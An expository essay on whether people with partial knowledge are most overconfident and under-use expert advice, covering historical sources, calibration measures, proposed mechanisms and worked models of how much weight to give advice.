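# Partial Knowledge, Overconfidence and Reliance on Advice

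## The claim and the terms it needs

According to a view that goes back at least to the sixteenth century, people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge more than beginners or experts do, and so rely too little on people who know more. Psychologists have mostly studied the parts of this view separately, with some measuring how confidence changes as people learn and others measuring how people respond to advice.

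Hong, Son and Kim (2026) open *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* with an everyday case. Someone wakes with a scratchy throat, thinks of calling a doctor, develops a cough, remembers that "a cold is going around" and decides not to call. Suppose this person has also spent five minutes reading a web page about the symptoms of common illnesses. Without that reading, they might have been uncertain enough to call. They now know enough to name an illness but, unlike a doctor, don't know which other illnesses start with the same cough.

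The story runs together three claims:

1. Overconfidence is greatest at intermediate knowledge.
2. Confidence governs the use of advice: the surer people are of their own judgement, the less they ask for advice and the less they change their minds when they get it.
3. People with intermediate knowledge therefore under-use advice.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, so one person can be more overconfident than another but less confident. Imagine a medical student who is 75% sure of a diagnosis and right half the time, and a consultant who is 95% sure and right nine times in ten. The student is overconfident by 25 points and the consultant by 5. Yet if confidence alone decides who asks for a second opinion, the student will ask more often. Other factors also affect who asks. Hong and colleagues mention the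 severity of the symptoms, time, money, insurance and stigma, any of which could outweigh the effect of confidence.

Their own experiments come unusually close to testing the whole chain. They randomly split 86 undergraduates into three groups: one received no medical information, one had five minutes with a sheet of diseases and symptoms, and one kept the sheet throughout. All the students then diagnosed invented patients and said how sure they were. The five-minute group was the most overconfident. In a second experiment, the same students could ask for more symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. The five-minute group asked at the first opportunity in 42% of cases, compared with 60% for each of the other groups. But the students could ask only for symptoms, not for a doctor's opinion, so the result bears on advice only by analogy. It also doesn't prove that confidence caused the difference,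 since five minutes with the sheet may have changed how useful more symptoms seemed.

### Montaigne, Pascal and Pope

The idea is much older than the experiments. In *On Vain Subtleties*, an essay he may have written as early as 1572, Montaigne distinguishes an "abecedarian" ignorance, which comes before learning, from a "doctoral" ignorance, which comes after it. In religion, his main example, simple people believe out of reverence and obedience, and the most learned believe after long study. Those in between fall into error because they follow their first impression and think others keep to the old path out of stupidity. Montaigne calls them mongrels who "trouble the world". He counts himself among them and tries to retreat as far as he can towards the ignorance he started from.

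Pascal took over the scheme and some of the wording in the *Pensées*, the notes he left at his death in 1662. People are born ignorant, and great minds, having gone through everything humans can know, find that they still know nothing, but their ignorance is "conscious of itself". Harper's *Pascal's Principle of Convergence* (2009) connects this learned ignorance with a 1440 treatise by Cardinal Nicholas of Cusa. Those in between have a smattering of knowledge, are proud of it and "get everything wrong". Another of Pascal's notes suggests how this happens. Ordinary people honour those of high birth. The "semi-clever" despise them, because birth is a matter of chance. The really clever honour them, for reasons of their own. So the half-educated have found the objection to the common view but not the reply to it.

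The best-known version of the claim is a line from Pope's *An Essay on Criticism* (1711), "A little learning is a dang'rous thing". Pope compares learning to a drink that intoxicates in small amounts and sobers in large ones, and the learner to a climber in the Alps who takes the first peaks for the last and then sees more rising behind them. The couplet just before the famous line advises readers to "make use of ev'ry friend" to learn their own defects. Pope thus put overconfidence and the need for advisers side by side, although that couplet belongs to a passage on pride, which his outline of the poem lists separately from "imperfect learning" as a cause of bad judgement.

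Montaigne, Pascal and Pope measured nothing, and they do not quite agree. Montaigne and Pascal make a claim about accuracy, that people in the middle judge worse than both the simple and the wise. Pope's comparison of a little learning to drunkenness is closer to the modern claim that confidence rises faster than accuracy, even if accuracy improves steadily with learning.

### Confidence against accuracy

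*Metacognition* is judging one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on that judgement. Psychologists separate monitoring (how sure am I that this is a cold?) from control (shall I call the doctor?). The claim about partial knowledge describes a fault in monitoring and its effect on control.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Well-calibrated people who say "80%" on many questions are right on about 80% of them. The *bias index* reduces the mismatch to one number:

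bias index = mean confidence − mean accuracy

Suppose Anna answers ten questions, gives each answer 80% confidence and gets six right. Her bias index is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. A positive value means overconfidence, and a negative value means underconfidence.

*Resolution*, a different skill, is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anna has none, because she is equally sure of everything. Ben also gets six out of ten, but he gives 90% confidence to each right answer and 65% to each wrong one. His mean confidence is 0.80 and his bias index is +0.20, the same as Anna's, but his resolution is perfect because he is surer of every right answer than of any wrong one.

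The difference matters for advice. If Ben takes his four least certain answers to an expert, the expert can correct all his mistakes, whereas Anna would have to pick four at random. But if Ben asks for help only when he is less than 60% sure, he will never ask, because his bias makes him more than 60% sure of even his wrong answers. Cara, who says she is 60% sure every time and gets six right, has no bias but still cannot tell which answers to check.

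The bias index can average zero when overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. A high value can also come from either high confidence or low accuracy, as the experiments with the symptom sheet show. In the first, the bias index of the five-minute group was about 16 points above that of the group with no information. The five-minute group was also about 9 points less accurate, much as Pascal would have predicted, so more than half of the difference came from worse diagnoses and only about 7 points from extra confidence. In the second experiment, the five-minute group's index was still about 12 points higher, but accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so most of the difference came from confidence.

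Someone with a low bias index can still be very confident in their wrong answers. David Dunning, a psychologist who studies self-assessment, said in an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that experts are better than novices at telling when they are right, but more confident than novices when they are wrong. An expert who is 95% sure of every answer and right on nine questions out of ten has a bias index of only +0.05, but is still 95% sure of the one wrong answer.

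### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things that researchers have called "overconfidence" and illustrate each with a ten-question quiz.

*Overestimation* is rating one's performance too high, as when a student thinks he got five answers right but got three. *Overplacement* is rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too certain of one's beliefs. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% certain contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

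These forms of overconfidence can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information rather than vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they shift both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and shift the estimate for others further. Suppose a student expects a score of five, but the quiz is hard and everyone gets two. She might guess three for herself and four for the rest, which overestimates her score and wrongly places her below the others. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets eight, she might guess seven for herself and six for the rest, which underestimates her score and wrongly places her above them.

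Beginners find most quizzes hard and experts find them easy. On Moore and Healy's account, difficulty alone should therefore make overestimation fall steadily from beginner to expert, while overplacement against people at the same level rises steadily. Two researchers studying the same people could find opposite trends, depending on which of the two they measured. Neither trend would peak at intermediate knowledge, so any peak that does appear there needs some further explanation.

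The most common method also fails to separate two of the forms of overconfidence. About three quarters of the overestimation studies ask people how sure they are of each answer, one question at a time. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overrates both their performance and the certainty of their belief, so a bias index calculated from such answers cannot separate the two either.

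### Seeking advice and taking it

*Advice seeking* is choosing to ask for advice, and *advice taking* is changing one's judgement after receiving it. A person can do much of one and little of the other. For example, a patient might consult three doctors and follow none of their advice.

For numerical judgements, researchers measure advice taking by the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

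Suppose someone guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, hears an adviser say 300, and settles on 230. The weight on advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice, here 30/100, or 0.30. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. The formula is undefined when the adviser agrees with the first guess, because the denominator is zero. It also does not suit questions with a few fixed answers, where researchers can instead count how often people switch.

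Giving advice little weight can be right. A surveyor, for example, should hardly move towards a stranger's guess about the bridge. *Egocentric discounting* is the mistake of giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement, and *over-reliance* means accepting advice that is worse. To identify any of these mistakes, a researcher needs to know how accurate both the person and the adviser are.

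The claim that people with intermediate knowledge under-use advice depends on comparing the weight they put on advice with the weight they should put on it. People who have learned something make better first estimates than beginners, so they should move less towards an expert. Say a beginner should put a weight of 1.0 on an expert's advice and puts 0.8, while someone half-trained should put 0.8 and puts 0.5. The half-trained person falls short by 0.3 and the beginner by 0.2, which would support the claim. If the half-trained person had put 0.7 on the advice, still less than the beginner, the shortfall would be only 0.1 and the claim would be false. Finding that people with some knowledge take less advice than beginners therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true.

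### The Dunning–Kruger effect and the meaning of "intermediate"

Many readers will know the claim as the Dunning–Kruger effect, usually from a graph in which confidence rises sharply to a peak called "Mount Stupid", falls into a "Valley of Despair" and climbs slowly back as knowledge grows. That graph does not come from data. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) call Mount Stupid an artistic invention and point out that its message comes from Pope. *Fake Graph* (2020) is by an English teacher who drew the curve on whiteboards for years to encourage discouraged students, then looked up the original article and found four points on each chart, one for each quarter of the students tested.

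The Dunning–Kruger effect, as originally reported in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), is the finding that the lowest scorers on a test overestimate their performance most. It compares different people on a single occasion and places the greatest overestimation at the bottom, whereas the claim about partial knowledge places it somewhere above the bottom. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) later reported a finding that does resemble the popular graph, in which confidence rises rapidly above accuracy after a few learning experiences, and called it the "beginner's bubble".

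The two patterns conflict less than they appear to. Even the lowest scorers on a grammar test know something of the language, because they have spoken it all their lives. Dunning told the McGill Office for Science and Society, for its article *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than with being uninformed. The article gives the example of a person who names Glasgow as the capital of Scotland. Nobody could make that mistake without knowing something about Scotland, whereas most people asked for the boiling point of mercury realize they don't know it. A low score can therefore reflect partial knowledge, and a test that no true beginners take cannot measure true beginners.

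Much then depends on what counts as intermediate, and researchers have no agreed definition. Here it means knowing more than a complete beginner and clearly less than an expert, but each study draws the lines in its own way. Researchers can measure knowledge by time spent learning, quiz marks or years in a profession, and the middle of one scale need not match the middle of another. A physician would consider all three of Hong and colleagues' groups beginners, since partial knowledge meant five minutes with a sheet of symptoms and the stand-ins for experts were undergraduates who were allowed to keep the sheet.

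## Why a little knowledge might raise confidence too fast

### Two curves and the gap between them

Overconfidence at any stage of learning is the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right. That gap can be widest in the middle even when both rise throughout, as in the invented numbers below.

| Stage | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
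| Intermediate | 75% | 50% | +25 points |
| Expert | 95% | 90% | +5 points |

From beginner to intermediate, confidence rises 45 points and accuracy only 25. From intermediate to expert, confidence rises 20 points and accuracy 40. Overconfidence peaks in the middle only if confidence rises faster than accuracy at first and more slowly later. If the experts were right only 65% of the time, the gap between their confidence and accuracy would be 30 points, and overconfidence would grow with learning.

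An explanation of the peak in overconfidence therefore has to cover why confidence rises faster than accuracy at first and why the gap narrows later. Some evidence supports the later narrowing. The John Templeton Foundation describes experiments by Yuhan Han and David Dunning in which experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were on average less overconfident than non-experts. But confidence itself need not fall at any point, although it does on the popular "Mount Stupid" graph.

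Psychologists have proposed at least five mechanisms, which can operate together.

### Rules drawn from a few cases

In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning traced the beginner's bubble to "exuberant and error-filled theorizing" after a handful of learning experiences. A learner sees a few cases, notices something they have in common, and applies it as a rule without exceptions.

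Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain rash have a certain illness. The chance that the first three such patients all have it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. About one learner in three will see this run and may conclude that the rash always means the illness. A learner who does will be nearly certain about the fourth patient, but has only a 70% chance of being right. The rule is still better than guessing, so accuracy has risen, but confidence has risen much further. The chance that the first ten patients all have the illness is under 3%, so almost every learner soon meets an exception and has to weaken the rule or add conditions to it. Sanchez and Dunning also describe a stage when later cases challenged learners' theories and confidence stopped rising for a while.

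Under this account, the bubble would appear very early, after a few cases. It would also be bigger in subjects where most rules have exceptions, such as medicine or investment, than in subjects where one example can teach a rule that always holds.

### A framework that fits too much

An introductory course gives students a basic framework of concepts, which psychologists call a schema. Atir and Dunning (2025) argue in *Learning More Than You Can Know* that this framework is loose enough to fit wrong interpretations of things the course never covered. Suppose someone who has just finished a first course in finance sees the made-up term "deferred yield ratio". They know what a yield is, what deferring a payment means and how ratios work, so they can put together a plausible meaning and mistake it for something they already knew. Someone who has never studied finance can't do this and admits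 to not knowing the term. A finance professor knows which ratios analysts use and notices that this isn't one of them.

Something similar may happen with ordinary quiz questions. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) propose that people first assess how familiar each answer looks, then use the most familiar one to search their memory, and then construct an explanation of why it is true. Nothing in these steps prompts them to look for reasons why it might be false. Someone with a little knowledge can construct an explanation but may lack the fact that would show it is wrong.

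In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), a talk published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Dunning reports that when he and his colleagues asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the sun, people were about 80% sure of their answers. Only 15% were right, fewer than the 25% expected from blind guessing. The answer is winter, but most people chose summer, probably because they knew, correctly, that things get hotter closer to a source of heat. Dunning attributes this kind of confidence to ordinary thinking rather than ego, though he thinks ego matters later, when people learn that they did badly.

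Atir and Dunning also found a second process, in which people who have taken a course start to see themselves as knowledgeable about the subject and infer that they must know its terms. In principle, a certificate could have this effect even if its holder learned nothing. In earlier research, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, Atir and colleagues found that the more people thought they knew about a topic, the more they claimed to know invented facts about it.

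On this account, overconfidence should be greatest just outside what a course covered, where questions sound familiar but the learner doesn't know the answers. It should shrink as the framework becomes precise enough to rule things out. Dunning reports that people who know more science are somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but their main advantage is in rejecting false ones.

### Ease mistaken for skill

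With practice, answers come faster and feel easier, and people may take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that the answers are right. But practice makes people faster even when they are applying a wrong rule. Park (2022) notes in *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning* that learners sped up during a later experiment by Sanchez and Dunning.

Students who reread their notes face the same problem. The page looks more familiar each time, but familiarity doesn't show whether they could recall its contents. According to the Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, trying to recall the material from memory reduces the overconfidence that comes from rereading.

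People usually speed up most over their first few attempts and much less after that. If confidence follows speed while accuracy improves more gradually, the gap between confidence and accuracy will widen and then narrow. Unlike the account based on hasty rules, this explanation doesn't require learners to have any theory about the task. If this explanation is right, two people with equal practice should be about equally confident, even if one of them is right far more often.

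### Not knowing what is missing

People can count the things they know they don't know, such as the capital of a country they have heard of, but not the things they have never heard of. Dunning calls the second kind of ignorance "invisible".

Suppose that out of 100 people with a cough and a sore throat, 50 have a cold, 20 have flu and 30 have one of several rarer illnesses. A doctor who knows all this is 50% sure that the next patient has a cold. Someone who has heard only of colds and flu, and knows how common they are relative to each other, splits all the probability between them and is 50/70, or 71%, sure. Both answer "a cold" and are right half the time, but the second person is overconfident by 21 percentage points despite making no error about the illnesses they know.

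By the same arithmetic, someone who knows only about colds would be 100% sure and overconfident by 50 points. In its simplest form, this mechanism puts the peak at the start of learning, as soon as a person knows one possible answer. The peak comes later only if beginners realize there must be other illnesses they can't name, and forget this once they can name a few.

People need some idea of what there is to learn about a subject before they can judge whether learning it is worth the effort. A patient who has never heard of a dangerous illness that starts with a sore throat cannot judge whether to read about it or call a doctor. This is one difficulty with the argument, made by economists, that most ignorance is rational because learning about most subjects isn't worth the effort. Dunning rejects that argument in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*.

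### Missing and selective feedback

Mistakes lower confidence only if people find out about them. A trainee might tell 100 patients that they have a cold when only 50 do. Eighty of the 100 get better, because many other illnesses also clear up by themselves. The other 20 go to a hospital, and the trainee never hears of them. Every patient the trainee does hear from has recovered, so all the diagnoses seem correct even though half were wrong.

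People also filter evidence themselves. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) showed in *When deciding creates overconfidence* that people tend to read new information as favouring whichever option is already ahead, which makes them overconfident in the decision they reach.

Poor feedback can sustain overconfidence at any level of knowledge, so it doesn't by itself produce a peak at intermediate levels. Trainees often have supervisors who correct them, while qualified people working alone may have nobody to do so. If poor feedback were the main cause, overconfidence might grow just after training ends.

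Good feedback doesn't always cure overconfidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites a 2025 study by Heck and colleagues of tournament chess players, who stayed overconfident despite years of results that fed into a public rating of their strength. Dunning says that players thought their ratings understated their true ability by up to 180 points on average. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 180 points above an opponent would expect to score about 74% of the available game points against them.

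### Park's model of experts and charlatans

Peter Park, a mathematician, tries to explain a puzzling result from Sanchez and Dunning's experiments. Learners found out after every answer whether they were right, yet their confidence rose, dipped and rose again along nearly the same path in every version of the experiment, even though average performance differed between versions. Park suggests that people inherited a way of estimating their prospects that suited ancestors who learned mainly from other people rather than from their own results.

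In the model, a student learns a skill, such as a way of finding food, from a teacher. An earlier version of Park's paper divides teachers into experts and charlatans. An expert has mastered the skill, so a student who imitates the expert is sure to master it eventually. A charlatan's guidance is useless, so the student progresses only through their own discoveries but wrongly credits the teacher for them. The student may also be attempting something impossible. Park compares an exam question, which the teacher has already solved, with a research problem, which may have no solution.

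The student can't at first tell which kind of teacher they have, because early progress is equally fast with both. The student's catches don't help, since each day's catch depends heavily on luck, and Park assumes that tracking many days' catches would take too much attention away from dangers such as ambushes. The student's only clue is therefore how much they have learned without yet mastering the skill.

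Confidence in this model is the payoff the student should expect from the next attempt:

expected payoff = chance that the skill is learnable × expected payoff if it is learnable

As the student learns more, the second factor rises, because they have probably covered a larger share of the skill. The first factor falls, because by now they would have mastered most skills that can be mastered. If *y* is the share of all skills that are impossible, and *S* is the share of learnable skills that require more knowledge than the student has so far, then for a student who hasn't finished:

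chance that the skill is impossible = *y* / (*y* + (1 − *y*) × *S*)

The next table applies this to invented numbers. In it, 5% of skills are impossible, and the payoff equals the share of the skill the student has learned, the simplest payoff rule Park considers. One unit of knowledge is the amount an average learnable skill requires.

| Knowledge so far | Chance the skill is impossible | Expected payoff if learnable | Expected payoff overall |
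|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 8% | 46% | 42% |
| 1.5 units | 19% | 67% | 54% |
| 3 units | 51% | 79% | 38% |
| 5 units | 89% | 85% | 10% |

The expected payoff rises, falls, and then rises again. The second rise occurs because learning from an expert eventually becomes faster than learning alone, so students can tell whether their teacher is an expert or a charlatan by timing their own progress. Timing also takes attention, so they put it off until the point when it would be best to leave a charlatan. Those who are learning slowly then leave for another skill and another teacher, while those who are learning quickly now know that the skill is learnable and stay. If they timed their progress at 3 units, the fast learners' confidence would jump from 38% to 79% and keep rising.

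Park proves only that confidence can follow this path. If every teacher were an expert, confidence would keep rising, provided that missing a fixed amount of knowledge matters less in a large skill than in a small one. It would also keep rising if the two speeds of learning differed from the start, because students would then leave charlatans at once. Park calls the model "almost certainly an oversimplification". It treats knowledge as a single quantity and teachers as either genuine or useless. It also requires that people in a laboratory, who have no teacher and see every answer marked, still use an estimate that evolved for other conditions.

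The model explains a hump in confidence, not a hump in overconfidence, because the student's estimate is right on average in the ancestral setting. People become overconfident when a modern task is harder than the inherited estimate allows for, and underconfident when it is easier.

The model also fits awkwardly with the claim about advice. A student's confidence here is in the skill and the teacher together, so a confident student has a reason to stay. Partly trained people would be prone to follow a charlatan for too long, which is a different fault from ignoring an expert. Park adds that students leave when they reach a certain level of experience, not when results are bad, so they leave at different times and the charlatan never faces many dissatisfied students at once.

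To test the theory, Park proposes giving some learners useful teachers and others useless ones, making some tasks impossible to learn, and letting people switch. The theory would be in doubt if confidence didn't change sharply at about the time people worked out what kind of teacher they had, if a larger share of impossible tasks didn't lower confidence, or if confidence closely followed each person's own noisy results. Failing to find the dip in one experiment would count less against it, because nobody can measure ancestral conditions well and the model allows many different curves.

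### Learning the wrong lesson from results

Park's students ignore their results. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe people who study their results carefully and end up further from the truth. (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths have a third account, in which low scorers respond too little to evidence.)

In this model, what a person achieves depends on their action, their ability, an outside condition they don't fully know, and luck. The person is certain that their ability is higher than it is, and never reconsiders. They update their beliefs about the outside condition by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. Therefore, when results disappoint, they can blame only the outside condition.

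In a simplified version with invented numbers, a manager has an ability of 50 but believes it is 60. The team's ability is also 50, which the manager correctly believes at first. Output is the sum of the two abilities, minus half the mismatch between the freedom the manager gives the team and the freedom that suits its ability. The manager gives the team 50 units of freedom, expects an output of 110 and gets 100.

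A manager who could not change how much freedom the team had would eventually estimate the team's ability at about 43, a modest error that does not reduce output. But this manager gives the team less freedom to suit its supposed ability, which lowers output and makes the team look even worse. The process stops when the manager believes that the team's ability is 30. They then expect an output of 60 + 30 = 90, and they get 100 − ½ × 20 = 90. Because this matches their expectation exactly, further feedback gives them no reason to doubt their own ability.

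Heidhues and colleagues show that the error is larger when a wrong action reduces output more. If each unit of mismatch lowered output by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, the manager would end up believing that the team's ability was 0, and output would fall to 60.

Underconfidence does much less damage. A manager who believed their ability was 40 would be pleasantly surprised at first and give the team too much freedom. But the manager would attribute the resulting loss to the team and bring their opinion of it back down. With the original cost of 0.5, this manager would settle on a team ability of about 57 and lose about 3 points of output.

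The model assumes overconfidence, although one variant shows how people could come to overrate their ability by overestimating their own contribution. The model has no stages of learning, so it gives no reason to expect a peak at intermediate knowledge. It also applies only where results depend on both a person's own ability and something else, such as a teammate's contribution, so it doesn't cover someone who takes a quiz alone and has every answer marked.

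It does, however, suggest how overconfidence could lead people to neglect advice. If the outside condition is the quality of an adviser or colleague, people who overrate themselves will gradually come to underrate that person and delegate less to them. They would neglect advice because they have low confidence in the other person as well as high confidence in themselves.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

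Another finding that overconfidence peaks at intermediate knowledge would not show what causes the peak. An introductory course gives students a few memorable cases, a loose framework, some practice and a short list of possibilities at once, so most of these accounts predict more overconfidence afterwards. Telling the accounts apart requires experiments that change one of these four things and hold the others constant.

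One way to test whether hasty rules or fluency causes the overconfidence bubble is to show two groups the same twenty cases in different orders, with one group seeing the exceptions first. If hasty rules are the cause, that group should have a smaller bubble. If fluency is the cause, the order should matter little, but printing the questions in a faint typeface should lower confidence without changing accuracy.

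Researchers could also give learners a list of possible illnesses before they diagnose anyone. If learners are overconfident because they don't know what is missing, the list should lower their confidence immediately, without feedback on past answers. The list might not help people with a loose framework, since each unfamiliar name could feel like something they understand. To separate the effect of a loose framework from that of self-image, researchers could invent two sets of finance terms, one made of words from the course and the other of words the students had never seen. Students with a loose framework should falsely claim to know only terms from the first set, whereas students who simply think of themselves as knowing finance should claim to know terms from both.

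If missing feedback causes the gap, complete and prompt feedback should shrink it, though the chess players are evidence that it sometimes won't. If people are blaming outside conditions, overconfidence should last longer in teams than in solo work with the same amount of feedback, and overconfident members should rate their teammates lower over time. Under Park's model, by contrast, the people who lose confidence midway should be the ones who look for a new teacher.

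## When a partly informed person should rely on an expert

Ignoring an expert is a mistake only if the expert's opinion would have helped. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler ask how much people should trust experts' answers to questions such as how to invest retirement savings or why a daughter has a fever. That depends on how wrong the expert is likely to be and how wrong the person would be without help. For numerical estimates, a short formula combines these two errors.

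### The best weight on advice

Suppose someone estimates the length of a bridge and then hears an expert's estimate. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so knowing one error would not help predict the other. A standard measure of accuracy is the *error variance*, the average of the squared errors. Someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 metres (roughly the size of a typical error) has an error variance of 20² = 400.

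If the person puts weight *w* on the advice, the error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × adviser's error variance

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2(1 − *w*) × own error variance + 2*w* × adviser's error variance = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

*w* = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

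Someone exactly as accurate as the adviser should therefore move halfway, and someone with nine times the adviser's error variance should move nine tenths of the way. At the best weight, advice reduces the person's error variance by

gain = (own error variance)² / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

People rarely know their own error variance, so they have to act on an estimate of it. If their estimate is too low, which is a form of overprecision, they will underestimate how much advice would help and give it too little weight.

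### Three people and one adviser

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser has a typical error of 10, and so an error variance of 100. Asking takes time and money, and each person would ask only if doing so reduced their error variance by more than 100.

| | True typical error | Believed typical error | Gain they expect | True gain | Asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 40 | 30 | 810 | 1,506 | Yes |
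| Intermediate | 20 | 10 | 50 | 320 | No |
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | No |

Advice costs 100. The beginner is overconfident but still expects to gain 810 from it, so they ask. The expert expects to gain 50 and is right not to ask. The intermediate also expects to gain 50 and doesn't ask, but would actually have gained 320.

The beginner and the intermediate both underestimate their typical error by 10, but this changes only the intermediate's decision. At a price of 100, people ask for advice only if they believe their typical error is above about 12.7. The beginner's believed error is still above that threshold. Overconfidence changes the decision when the true error is above the threshold and the believed error is below it, as with the intermediate. People with intermediate knowledge could therefore under-use advice even if overconfidence didn't peak at their level. A peak could also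 do no harm if the price were low enough. At a price of 10, the intermediate would ask too.

Now suppose a friend passes on the expert's estimate for free. The intermediate believes their own estimate is as accurate as the expert's, so they give the expert's a weight of 0.5 when the best weight is 0.8. The error variance is then 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 100 = 125, compared with 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 100 = 80 at the best weight. The beginner gives the expert's estimate a weight of 0.9 instead of the best weight of 0.94, which raises the error variance by only about 3.

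Even so, badly weighted advice took the intermediate from 400 to 125. Never asking costs this person much more than discounting the answer.

### Biased advisers and shared errors

The formula assumes that the adviser is unbiased. Suppose instead that the adviser overestimates by 20 on average, with the same scatter as before. The average squared error is then 100 + 20² = 500, and the intermediate's best weight falls from 0.8 to 400/900, or 0.44. A weight of 0.5, which was too low for the unbiased adviser, is now slightly too high. (If people knew the size of the bias, they could simply subtract it.)

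The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, illustrates how large such biases might be with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Outsiders can often find out who pays an expert, but they have more trouble spotting a bias that a whole field shares, because any second expert they consult will probably share it too.

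The two people's errors may also be correlated. Someone who has read one introductory book may have picked up the same mistakes as the expert who recommended it. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the expert's estimate rises from 0.8 to 1. The intermediate should then adopt that estimate, because averaging in their own would not improve it.

When advisers share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose each doctor endorses a diagnosis 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If the diagnosis starts with a 50% chance of being right, one doctor's endorsement raises that chance to 80%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. But if the second doctor always repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. Goldman argues formally that a guru's blind followers likewise add no evidence, and neither do people who follow the guru only some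 of the time, provided they are as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does hold for the automatic copying in this example. Someone who reads ten websites that all repeat one source has heard one opinion, but may feel that they have researched the question thoroughly.

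### When knowledge makes advice more useful

In the formula, knowledge and advice are what economists call *substitutes*, meaning that the more people have of one, the less they gain from the other. The gain from advice falls from 1,506 for the beginner to 320 for the intermediate and 50 for the expert.

But the formula assumes that everyone gets the same answer from the adviser. In practice, a person has to notice the problem, ask a sensible question and understand the reply. Goldman points out that some outsiders can't follow an expert's evidence, while others can follow it but can't tell whether it is true. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, add that people often have to identify the right question before they can look for an answer.

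Suppose the beginner describes the problem so badly, and misunderstands so much of the reply, that the advice they take away has a typical error of 100 instead of 10. Their gain falls from 1,506 to 221, while the intermediate, who asks clearly and understands the answer, still gains 320. Knowledge and advice are now *complements*, at least between these two levels, because knowing something makes advice more useful.

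Whether a person needs some knowledge of a subject to use an expert well probably depends on the task. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous can hand it to an expert without knowing anything about mushrooms, but someone with a legal dispute may not know which facts to tell a lawyer.

If knowledge and advice are complements, people with intermediate knowledge should ask for advice more than beginners do. Finding that they ask more would not show that they ask enough, and beginners who seldom ask may be sensibly avoiding answers they can't use.

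### Choosing between experts

Goldman's paper is about a person who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which is more credible. Goldman calls this person a *novice*, meaning someone who has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge the experts. Novices can draw on five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments on each side. A novice who can't check the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, although skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can create the same impression.
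2. Agreement from other experts, if they reached their views at least partly independently.
3. Ratings by other experts, including degrees and professional qualifications.
4. Signs of bias or a financial interest.
5. Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether a prediction was right.

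Overconfident people with partial knowledge fall outside Goldman's definition because they trust their own opinions enough to judge experts by them. Scientists also judge each other by their own opinions, which works if those opinions are good. Suppose a man rates two advisers, one who is right 90% of the time and one who guesses, by how often they agree with him on yes-or-no questions. If he is right on 60% of the questions, and his errors are independent of theirs, the good adviser agrees with him 58% of the time and the guesser 50%, so he slowly learns to prefer the good one. If he is right on only 40%, the good adviser agrees with him 42% of the time and the guesser still 50%, so he comes to prefer the guesser.

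Partial knowledge can lead people to do worse than chance, as Americans did when they answered Dunning's question about the Earth's distance from the sun. Unlike beginners, these people have opinions of their own to judge experts by, and those opinions mislead them. They would do better to judge experts by their track records, as Goldman's novices do.

Goldman accepts that track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the past testimony of rival witnesses. The philosopher Neil Levy is more sceptical. In *Do your own research!* (2022), he argues that impostors can easily mimic the signs on Goldman's list, and that outsiders depend on scientific institutions and the rest of civil society to tell them whom to trust. He thinks people can more easily learn which fields deserve less trust, and cites research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' political and economic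 predictions were no more reliable than those of non-experts.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

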